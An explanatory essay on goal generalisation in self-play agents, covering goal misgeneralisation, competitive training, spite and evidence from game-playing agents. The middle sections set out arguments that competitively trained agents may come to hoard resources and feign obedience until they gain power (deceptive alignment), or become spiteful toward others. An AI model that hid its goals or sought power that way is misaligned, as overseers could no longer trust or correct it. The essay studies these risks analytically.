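# Goal generalisation and cooperation in agents trained by self-play

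## What is self-play, and what does it mean for a trained agent's goal to generalise?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play with copies or past versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have used self-play to build very strong players of backgammon, Go, chess, poker and several video games. An agent can finish this training without having played with a human. Whether it will then cooperate with one depends partly on its skill and partly on the goal it learned, and a skilled agent may have learned a goal that doesn't lead it to cooperate.

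### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. For example, in the sumo game from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), by Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, two simulated bodies stand in a round arena, and each has to knock the other over or push it out. At every time step both agents observe and act, and the physics simulator computes the result. The winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions that preceded a high score become more likely. In the next bout the updated policy meets an opponent that has also improved, and the process repeats.

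In the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) the opponent simply is the learner's environment. Seen this way, self-play is ordinary reinforcement learning in a world that gets harder whenever the learner gets better. That matters because a beginner who faces a champion loses whatever it does, and so learns almost nothing about which of its moves were good, while a champion who faces a beginner wins whatever it does. Against an equal, small differences in play decide the result. Bansal and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, and their agents learned to duck, tackle and fool opponents although no part of the reward mentioned any of these. (The agents did need some help at first: for roughly the first tenth of training they also earned reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, since a body that cannot walk never wins by accident.)

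*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a thought experiment about a version of Go with only black stones, where the aim is to surround as much of the board as possible. The player lines the edge with stones and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game can occupy people for millennia.

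The curriculum can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without improving overall. The usual remedy is to keep old versions and draw opponents from them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to draw them: always the latest version, all past versions with equal probability, only the more recent ones, or a weighted draw. One weighting is (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's chance of beating a given old version and p is a positive number, so the hardest opponents come up most often.

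The best choice of opponent seems to depend on the game. Bansal and colleagues found that training against the most recent opponent let one agent pull ahead early while the other never recovered, and that training against randomly chosen older opponents made learning steadier. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports the reverse for a card game. Training against the current policy worked better by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points on three measures, apparently because old versions kept making mistakes that the learner already knew how to exploit.

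In population play, several agents train together, each meeting the others as partners or opponents. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the program draws pairs of agents from the population, trains them together for a while and records how they perform. It then replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, after making small random changes to the settings that control how the copies learn. The co-players are more varied than in plain self-play, but they still come from the same training process and include no humans unless the designers add them.

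### Three kinds of game

What an agent can learn about other players depends on how the game rewards them. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the reward for the player choosing the row, and the second is the reward for the player choosing the column.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
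| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

(The sumo game misses this definition slightly, because a draw costs both wrestlers 1000.)

In a common-payoff game all players receive the same score. Suppose a human and an agent share a kitchen in which one finished soup needs a plate and one pot still needs an onion. The agent stands nearer the serving counter, so the work goes fastest if it takes the plate. The numbers are only illustrative:

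| | Agent adds onion | Agent fetches plate |
|---|---|---|
| Human adds onion | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Human fetches plate | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Between these lie mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) offers the case of a football team whose players earn a bonus for each goal they score themselves. They all still want to win, but each would now rather be the one who shoots. A social dilemma is the harsher sort of mixed-motive game, where each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the jail terms that Zhang and colleagues use, written as negative payoffs:

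| | Other lies to the police | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to the police | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| Confesses | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against given co-players. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence from two years to one if the other prisoner lies, and from eight years to seven if the other confesses. Confessing is therefore the best response to either choice, so both prisoners confess and serve seven years each, when they could have served two each if both had lied.

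Players are at a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to all the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual confession is one example. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. The kitchen has two equilibria in which each cook sticks to one job: either the human adds the onion and the agent fetches the plate, or they swap jobs.

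This difference in equilibria explains a good deal about where self-play works. As Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable and come with a worst-case guarantee. An agent that has learned its half of an equilibrium can play a stranger and do no worse, on average, than the result guaranteed by the equilibrium. In the kitchen, strategies are not interchangeable in this way and there is no such guarantee. If the human plays a part from one equilibrium and the agent a part from the other, they both fetch plates, or both fetch onions. This mismatch can arise because self-play settles a pair of copies on one division of labour, while a human newcomer may have settled on another. Dafoe and colleagues add that two-player zero-sum games give agents no opportunity to learn to cooperate, since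 there is never a joint gain.

### The reward in training and the goal afterwards

The reward is a number that the training program computes to adjust the policy. The goal is what the finished policy appears to pursue, judged from the outcomes it steers towards when circumstances change. Training does not copy the reward into the policy as its goal. It only favours policies that score well in the situations that came up, and many different goals may score equally well there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it.

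Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the definition that later work builds on in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of that reward after some aspect of its environment changes, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

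Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves during training, and the policy had mostly learned to go right, although it picked up displaced coins somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

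Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit this behaviour, so the researchers tested which was correct by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic, a second component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

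Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. That is encouraging, but the method requires designers to know in advance which two goals they need to distinguish.

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it lacks the skill to act well there, for example by falling into pits or walking back and forth. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalisation failure. Their formal definition separates it from a failure of goal generalisation by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a list of possible goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they compared a policy that walked reliably to the square where the target used to be with one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They calculated a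 probability of 0.9999 that the first was goal-directed and 0.07 that the second was. The calculation becomes intractable for anything much larger than a grid, and Langosco and colleagues concede that multi-agent systems do not fit the scheme naturally. For agents trained by self-play, the definition is therefore best taken as a guide to what to look for in behaviour.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model will probably reduce blunders, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at achieving the wrong thing.

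The way learned goals generalise is also largely predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one target and then on a second. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Training had not fixed these choices, but a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so later training may not correct an early goal.

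Predicting which preference will form is harder. Shape generally mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose by colour 89% of the time. These experiments establish that goals can generalise in unintended ways, but all the agents were alone in their mazes, so the experiments don't show what happens to a goal that concerns another player.

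### Coordination failure and goal conflict

An agent can be a poor partner for a human for two different reasons. In a coordination failure, both want the same outcome but miss it because their habits or expectations do not match. In a goal conflict, the agent's learned goal ranks the outcomes differently from the human's. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, between miscoordination and conflict.

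Carroll and colleagues give an example of coordination failure from their simplified version of the video game Overcooked. One soup is ready and another pot is not yet full. The best plan is for the human to add an onion while the agent plates and delivers the soup, but the human is standing near the plates and goes for one. An agent that expects its partner to play optimally will assume that the human is about to turn round for the onion, and will keep heading for a plate itself. The pot then stays unfilled, even though both want soup served.

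As an example of goal conflict, suppose an agent is trained in contests between two cooks, where its score is its own deliveries minus its rival's. It then works in a kitchen with a human who cares only about the total number of deliveries. The agent predicts the human's movements accurately, but it uses those predictions to stand in the only passage to the serving counter until its own soup is ready.

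Both kitchens serve too few soups, so an observer cannot tell from the total alone which kind of failure occurred. The experimenter has to put the agent in a new situation where it is still competent but the candidate goals would lead to different actions. In the second kitchen, the experimenter could wait until the human is carrying a finished soup and the agent has nothing to deliver. An agent that aims for a high total will step aside, while one that aims to keep its lead will stay put. The experimenter also needs a control, such as a moment when the agent must leave the passage to make its own delivery, to check that it can step aside at all.

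*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this kind of check to maze agents. It scores them on levels where the goals agree, and on levels where the goals disagree, it also scores them on the suspected substitute goal. In one of its games, a level has at most three chests within reach and each chest takes one key, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

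Another test, which follows from the argument by Ngo and colleagues about planning agents, is to give the agent a better prediction of what the human will do next. If the two were failing to coordinate, the partnership should improve. If their goals conflict, it may well get worse, because the agent can now block the passage at the right moment.

In two-player zero-sum training, the best move for scoring as much as possible is always also the best move for leaving the other player with as little as possible. Even a perfect record of wins is therefore no evidence about which of these goals the agent has learned. The worry that competition breeds harmful goals can start from this ambiguity.

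## Why might competitive training produce goals that conflict with human interests?

### How much a winning record leaves open

A simple illustration, not taken from the literature, shows how wide the ambiguity is. Suppose the agent tries to maximise u1 + w·u2, where u1 is its own score, u2 is the other player's score, and w is how much it values the other's score relative to its own. At w = 1 it values both scores equally, at w = 0 it is indifferent to the other player, and at any negative w it prefers the other player to lose.

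In a zero-sum game u2 is always −u1, so the sum u1 + w·u2 becomes (1 − w)·u1. When w is below 1, this is the agent's own score multiplied by a positive number, which doesn't change which play is best. An agent with w = 0.9, which cares about its opponent nearly as much as itself, plays the same way as an agent with w = −5, which cares mainly about lowering its opponent's score. In a common-payoff game u2 equals u1, the sum becomes (1 + w)·u1, and every w above −1 gives the same best play. So an agent could train on both kinds of game, play both perfectly, and still have any w between −1 and 1.

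The agent could then face a choice that neither kind of game contains. Outcome A gives each player 3 points, while outcome B gives the agent 2 and the other player nothing. If w is the weight the agent puts on the other player's points, A is worth 3 + 3w to it and B is worth 2, so it picks A only if w is above −1/3. If w is −1/2, the agent values A at 1.5 and B at 2, so it picks B and gives up one point of its own to deprive the other player of three.

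This choice can detect only hostility, because an indifferent agent also takes A. To detect indifference, we need a choice where helping lowers the agent's own payoff. For example, helping could give the agent 2 and the other player 3, while not helping gives the agent 3 and the other player 0. The agent then helps only if w is above 1/3.

Including choices like these in training would narrow the range of weights. An agent rewarded for its own score gets more from A than from B, so training would work against weights below −1/3. It would also work against weights above 1/3, because helping in the second choice lowers the agent's score by one point. Mixed-motive training on an agent's own score therefore pushes it away from spite, but towards indifference rather than kindness.

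When several goals would earn an agent the same score in training, other factors determine which one it learns, and competition may be one of them. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo argues that agents trained among competitors will probably come to want resources and influence, and that later training may only teach them to hide this. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that some forms of competition favour agents that want others to do badly. Both works make conceptual arguments and report no experiments of their own.

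### Ngo's argument about core motivations

Ngo discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. It needs a long series of tasks to learn from, and Ngo suspects that designing them by hand will be very hard. In Go, self-play produces the tasks automatically. Developers might therefore put many agents into a large simulated world and let each agent's progress create new problems for the others. Ngo takes this route to AGI seriously because human intelligence evolved in roughly this way, among other humans.

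Ngo's first premise is that when agents compete in a shared world, their interactions shape their behaviour more than the reward function does. For example, agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions in order to gather more than their competitors. Developers would care far more about those skills than about the food, so Ngo expects them to choose reward functions that matter little in themselves and serve mainly to make the agents compete and cooperate. Replacing food with another prize might then make little difference to how the agents develop.

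Penalising bad behaviour is hard because the simulated tasks needn't correspond to anything people want done. If one simulated forager tricks another out of its food, it isn't obvious whether the designers should punish the trick or welcome it as a sign of intelligence.

The second premise is that a few kinds of behaviour help in almost every situation. Ngo expects these to include gathering resources and building coalitions. An agent will usually do better with more supplies and more allies, so training keeps reinforcing both habits. The agent may end up pursuing them for their own sake, as a mouse does on a small scale when it collects more keys than it has chests to open. Ngo calls a goal of this sort a core motivation. Ngo and colleagues later stated the general rule that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward,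 and they gave acquiring resources as one example.

Ngo asks how an agent gets its goal, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a better-known argument, starts with an agent that already has one and points out that resources and survival are useful means to almost any final goal. An agent with a core motivation to gather resources has a reason to continue even after they stop being useful, unlike an agent that gathers them only as a means.

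The third premise concerns fine-tuning after the simulation. Evolution took a very long time to give humans abstraction, long-term memory and the ability to model other minds, but a person with those abilities can learn a modern job in a few years. Ngo expects AI to follow the same pattern, with long pretraining among other agents and then short fine-tuning on the real task. He doubts that such short fine-tuning will reliably change the agent's core motivations, for roughly the same reason that a few years of education don't remove people's basic drives.

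Ngo gives the example of an agent that learned to amass resources during pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive, but they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose the goal of amassing resources, or it might keep the goal and realise that the best way to achieve it in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. The developers see a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely, because it takes only "one additional inference", while the alternative requires removing a goal that was reinforced throughout pretraining.

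The argument depends heavily on this last step, which is also its least secure. Fine-tuning adjusts whatever in the network contributed to a poor score, without comparing whether it would take less change to remove the motive for hoarding or to teach the agent to hide it. If the agent begins by hoarding, each episode of hoarding lowers its reward and should weaken the motive, so the agent has to start hiding the motive before it fades. Once it does, the hoarding stops and so does the pressure on the motive. Ngo and colleagues give two reasons why an agent in that position would keep scoring well: its supervisors become more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and training becomes less likely to change its goals.

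The early preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents outlasted later training, which supports part of the premise, but not the part about feigning.

People disagree widely about how likely feigned obedience (usually called deceptive alignment) is. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that it depends on four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, the sceptic estimates the probability at between 0.1% and 1%, and the advocate at 40%. Both works focus on language models, so these estimates don't apply directly to agents trained in simulated competition, but such a wide gap suggests that nobody has a good way of estimating the probability.

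Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) includes the claim that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI, on the grounds that competition with other humans plausibly drove much of our deception, manipulation and hunger for power. Ngo offered this tentatively, adding that he did not believe all eight claims as stated.

### Four routes to spite

Ngo's chief executive would harm people if they kept it from getting more resources, whereas a spiteful agent might harm them even when it had nothing to gain. Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The spite can be directed at everyone, at those who have wronged the agent, or at one group. Punishing someone purely to deter future wrongdoing doesn't count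 as spite.

Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with conflict that both sides would ordinarily prefer to avoid. Fighting usually destroys something that each side values, so both have a reason to settle. A spiteful agent minds the damage less because the other side suffers it too, and values victory more because the other side ends up with less. It will therefore accept a greater risk of fighting. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce such an agent.

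Spite can benefit a player by acting as a commitment device that changes what other players do. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose both get 3 points if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An ordinary driver who is sure the other will keep going swerves, to get 1 rather than 0. A spiteful driver with w = −1/2, who subtracts half the other's points from its own, doesn't swerve, because it values swerving at 1 − 2 = −1 and crashing at 0. Ordinary drivers who know this swerve, so the spiteful driver gets 4 points without crashing.

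Macé and colleagues draw on economic models in which agents pursue their own preferences, while selection depends on how well they fare. In those models, if nobody can observe an agent's preferences, selection favours neither wanting others to do well nor wanting them to do badly. In self-play, a spiteful driver that meets an exact copy of itself crashes and scores 0, so this route to spite seems more plausible in a varied population, where some of the other drivers give way.

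In other settings, harming the other player is a direct proxy for reward because it raises the agent's score whatever the other player believes. This is most obvious when training selects agents on their relative performance. In the earlier example, option A gives both players 3, while option B gives the agent 2 and the other player 0. If training rewards the agent's own score, A is better. But if training keeps whichever agent has the higher score, A produces a tie and B produces a win, so selection favours the agent that chooses B, even though B lowers both players' scores.

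An agent that maximises its lead over a single rival maximises u1 − u2, which is equivalent to giving the rival's score a weight of w = −1. It has learned exactly what the selection rule favours, but that rule is poorly suited to a world where people want both players to do well. In a two-player zero-sum game, maximising the lead is the same as maximising the agent's own score, because the lead is always twice that score. In mixed-motive games, however, an action that increases the agent's lead can lower its own score.

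The strength of the pressure towards spite depends on how the designers arrange the contest. With many agents and a single winner, harming one rival helps only when that rival would otherwise have come first. If the program ranks agents that never meet, they can't gain rank by harming each other. Carroll and colleagues' program also selected agents by performance, but in a shared kitchen like theirs, an agent that ruins its partner's soup lowers its own score by the same amount. Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven factors that can lead groups of AI systems to fail, but the pressure towards spite comes specifically from rewarding rank among agents that can hurt each other.

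An agent that learns from human behaviour may learn from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, and spite would then help it predict or reproduce what they do. Macé and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who take revenge often aren't thinking about deterrence. In economic games, for example, players take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Macé and colleagues also mention that human negotiators tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, which could encourage spiteful policies in systems that learn from human examples.

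An agent might also learn a reasonable strategy and take it too far. Suppose that multi-agent training settles on a grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then punishing it forever. Nobody defects while everyone follows this strategy, so the punishment never happens in training and the agent is never penalised for making it excessive. If the agent then meets a human who defects by accident, it may respond with a severity that was never tested in training. Macé and colleagues suggest that a plain desire to punish might also be simpler for a network to represent than a calculation of how much punishment is needed to deter defection.

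Of these four ways of acquiring spite, imitation isn't available to an agent trained only against copies of itself, because it requires human data. Ranking seems the most worrying for competitive self-play because it requires neither observable preferences nor an error of generalisation.

### Path dependence

When several goals fit the training equally well, which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes two ways these biases might work. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. Similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution if path dependence is low.

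In Macé and colleagues' account of high path dependence, an agent first picks up a loose set of proxies, or motives that roughly track reward, such as "harm other agents in situations like this one". These later become a fairly coherent goal. Once the agent also understands its training well enough to score highly for the sake of that goal, further training does little to change it. Ruthless competition early in training could therefore strongly affect the agent's final goal, even if later training were entirely cooperative.

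This gives developers an opportunity to shape the early period, but only if they can predict which proxies a given environment produces and what goal those proxies will turn into. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can. The mismatch between policy and critic in the CoinRun experiment is another reason for doubt.

If training has low path dependence, the final agent depends on the training objective as a whole and the inductive biases, so an early period of competition has no lasting effect. This weakens Ngo's argument, because the chief executive's love of resources would survive only if the biases happened to favour an agent that feigns obedience, not simply because it came first. But it makes the argument about relative score more direct. If training reliably finds the agent that best fits the objective, and the objective is to finish ahead of everyone else, that agent may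 well be spiteful. Developers would then have to reduce the total amount of competitive training, because changing its timing would achieve nothing.

The evidence on path dependence is mixed. For high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised quite differently after the same fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning set-ups that succeed on one run and fail on the next. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network gets an arithmetic task wrong on new examples for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. He describes the two cases as ends of a continuum and leans slightly towards low path dependence. But he finds path dependence especially common in reinforcement learning, so high path dependence is perhaps the safer assumption for self-play agents.

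Macé and colleagues also say that one finding that would persuade them to give up is that neural networks, even after extensive training in mixed-motive games, never learn proxies that depend on whether other agents get what they want. Without such proxies, a network could still learn to block and grab, but it couldn't be spiteful in their sense.

### How far the argument goes

The algebra shows that harmful goals are compatible with perfect play, not that they are likely. A third of the range between −1 and 1 lies below −1/3, but this isn't a one-in-three chance of spite, because we have no reason to think training picks weights evenly from the range. The simplest goal that fits a contest may just be to win, with no further preference about the opponent. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo himself gave a good example of the gap between what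 selection rewards in theory and what it produces. Breeders have selected dogs for a long time, and a dog that took over the world would in some abstract sense satisfy that selection best, but breeding hasn't pushed dogs' motivations in that direction.

The best answer is that the two arguments don't rely on possibility alone. Dogs rarely had the chance to gain by seizing power, whereas a forager in Ngo's simulated world would gain from extra resources almost every day. Ranking likewise rewards an agent whenever it overtakes a rival by damaging it. A goal can also conflict with people's interests without being spiteful. An indifferent agent (w = 0) would take 3 points and leave a human with nothing rather than take 2 and leave the human with 3. This answer makes indifference combined with a desire for resources fairly plausible. It gives much less reason to expect spite, except where designers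 use ranking.

A second doubt is whether the policies that self-play produces have goals that could conflict with human interests. A Go program turns board positions into moves. It may act as though it wants to win, but there is no reason to think it wants anything that people could help or obstruct outside the game. Ngo accepts the general point, noting that agents trained to excel at Go and StarCraft don't seem to have very general cognitive skills.

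Ngo and colleagues reply that they needn't claim much about existing networks, only that goal-directed planning will become more common as developers build systems for long and varied tasks. They also expect a goal to generalise when the concepts that define it do. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, apparently because it had learned a concept of following instructions that wasn't tied to one language. The goal of outdoing others could broaden in the same way. This is a fair reply, but it makes their argument a prediction about future systems. Present game-playing agents can show whether a competitive goal carries over to a slightly different game, but their lack of apparent ambitions outside games is weak evidence either way.

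Human evolution is Ngo's main evidence that multi-agent training can produce general intelligence and that it would be dangerous. But evolution also produced honesty, friendship and self-sacrifice, as a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Eight claims*. If competition among humans gave rise to cooperative motives, competition among artificial agents might too. The same reader doubted that a system trained to please human judges would be any less deceptive than one trained among other agents.

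Another participant replied that those motives depended on particular conditions, and quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's example of a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. The carrier's own child has an even chance of having the gene, so rescuing such children saves five copies of the gene for each one lost. Rescuing distant cousins loses more copies than it saves.

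Copies in self-play share every parameter, which makes them more closely related than siblings, but this generally doesn't lead them to cooperate. The usual algorithm credits each move with the score of the copy that made it, so a move that helps only the other copy gets no credit. Designers can change that, and an environment where allies matter would reward some cooperation anyway. Ngo's own premise is that agents will learn to build coalitions.

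The more serious difficulty is that the cooperation might not include humans. Humans often treat members of their own group well and outsiders very badly, and Macé and colleagues cite theories that trace this to competition between groups. An agent that learned to cooperate in a world without humans may have learned to cooperate only with agents like itself. So the example of evolution supports some optimism about how such agents would treat each other, but less about how they would treat us.

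Language models raise a different objection because they train on an enormous amount of human text before any competitive training. In 2020 Ngo thought that OpenAI's GPT-3 came closer than any other AI to his picture of long pretraining followed by brief fine-tuning, though he wasn't sure it was useful to describe it as having motivations. But a model doesn't gain resources or allies by predicting text. If early motives resist a short period of later training, as Ngo argues in his third premise, then whatever decency a model absorbs from human writing should also resist a short period of competition, which would protect people.

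Human writing, however, contains plenty of revenge and rivalry along with the decency, so a model could learn spite by imitation before any competitive training. Good motives also may not be enough if the model has bad ones too. Ngo and colleagues allow that a model could learn several goals at once, some of them good enough to prevent serious misbehaviour, but they give the example of a model that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that it considers honest and we would not. The protection good motives offer also depends on the competitive phase being short, and a developer who finds that contests make a model more capable has a reason to lengthen it.

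## Have game-playing agents carried competitive goals into new situations?

Researchers have several times moved agents from a competitive game into a new situation, but usually to test their capabilities. Such tests don't establish what an agent's goal is, because agents with different goals can get the same result. Better evidence about goals comes from agents trained alongside scripted characters instead of copies of themselves. Some of these agents kept following a partner, or preparing for an attack, after this no longer earned them reward. The experiments did not find any agent that kept trying to beat others when moved from a contest to a shared task, but none included a test that could have detected this.

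### Wrestling and hide-and-seek

Bansal and colleagues put one of their humanoid sumo wrestlers in the ring alone. They replaced its information about the opponent with zeros and pushed it with a simulated wind it had never encountered. The wind struck every 50 time steps and then faded by a tenth at each step. A trial ended when the wrestler fell, left the ring or reached 500 steps. At the weakest force, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average, while a humanoid trained only to walk lasted 179. At three times that force, the averages were 123 and 95.

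The wrestler carried over a skill. An opponent had shoved it throughout training, while the walker had never been pushed. Staying upright would help with almost any goal the wrestler might have learned, and with no opponent present, the test could not show whether it would attack one. Testing its goal would require a second body in the ring and a signal that no match was under way. Without that signal, a wrestler that attacks may simply be treating the situation as another match.

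OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned a wider range of skills. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed up to three hiders and three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Every hider scored +1 at each time step when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Apart from a penalty for straying too far, the agents got no other reward, even for using the boxes or ramps.

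After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in with a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along while gripping the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

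The hiders also divided the work. During the preparation period, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. A single network controlled every hider and seeker, and each player's input showed who was on which team, so the same policy helped some agents and thwarted others according to their team label. Team-mates always received the same score and opponents the opposite one, so an agent indifferent to everybody else's score would have played in the same way. The behaviour therefore need not reflect goodwill towards team-mates or hostility towards opponents. The games don't show how the policy would treat someone on neither team.

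Baker and colleagues then gave their hide-and-seek agents five new tasks. The agents had to count the boxes that had moved out of sight on each side, lock a box and return to their starting point, lock four boxes in an order they had to discover, put boxes on marked sites, and build a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents trained to explore by a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups at returning, locking in order and placing boxes. They were slightly worse than the explorers at counting. They also learned to build the shelter a little more slowly than the agents with no earlier training, although hiders had been building shelters for most of their training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for the network to reuse them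 separately.

We can't learn much about the agent's goals from these tests. Before each task, the researchers reset the network's final layer, and for every task except counting they then trained the agent on the new task's own reward. That training could have replaced any goal the agent already had. A better test would leave the network unchanged, remove the seekers and add a team-mate who needs a ramp for something else. If the hider still dragged the ramp away and locked it, it would have kept a defensive habit after the seekers were gone.

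### Capture the Flag with human team-mates

Capture the Flag comes closer to the question of cooperation with humans, because people played alongside the agents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents together on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base within five minutes, on randomly generated maps. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base.

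A single win or loss says very little about which of thousands of actions were good, and agents that trained on this result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward, a table of points for 13 kinds of event such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Training worked on two levels. Each agent learned to maximise its expected total of internal reward,

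Σ γ^t · w(ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the event at time t, w(ρ_t) is the number of points in the agent's table for that event (this w is not the weight on another player's payoff), and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. Meanwhile, the program replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, as in the population play that Carroll and colleagues used, but here the copying and the random changes extended to the table of points. In this way, selection for winning decided what each agent would find rewarding.

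Early in training, the reward tables gave a lot of weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. This is close to the route to spite that Macé and colleagues describe, in which harming another player is a direct proxy for success. But the table is a training signal and doesn't show what goals the finished agent has. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test whether the agents would keep tagging opponents once tagging no longer helped them win.

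In the human test, 40 people with experience of such games played in randomly mixed teams, on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they could not talk to one another. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a team-mate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with team-mates they had never met, including humans.

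Individual skill could explain the same result, because a strong enough agent might win some games for its team while ignoring its partner. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for humans. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while humans took 559. Accuracy was only part of their advantage, since they still won more often than humans when the researchers lowered their accuracy to human level.

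In the rating formula that Jaderberg and colleagues used, a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings, with no term for how well they work together. The odds of winning are 10^(D/400), where D is the team's total minus its opponents' total. Two agents have even odds against two equal agents. Replacing one of them with a human lowers the team's odds to 1 to 19, a 5% chance of winning. If skills simply add, replacing the other agent too divides the odds by 19 again, to 1 to 361. Two humans would then beat two agents in roughly one game in 362, probably too rarely to show up in a small tournament. So we should expect humans to win only with an agent as a teammate, even if the agent ignores them. Pairing the same agent with a partner who stands still would show how much it achieves by itself.

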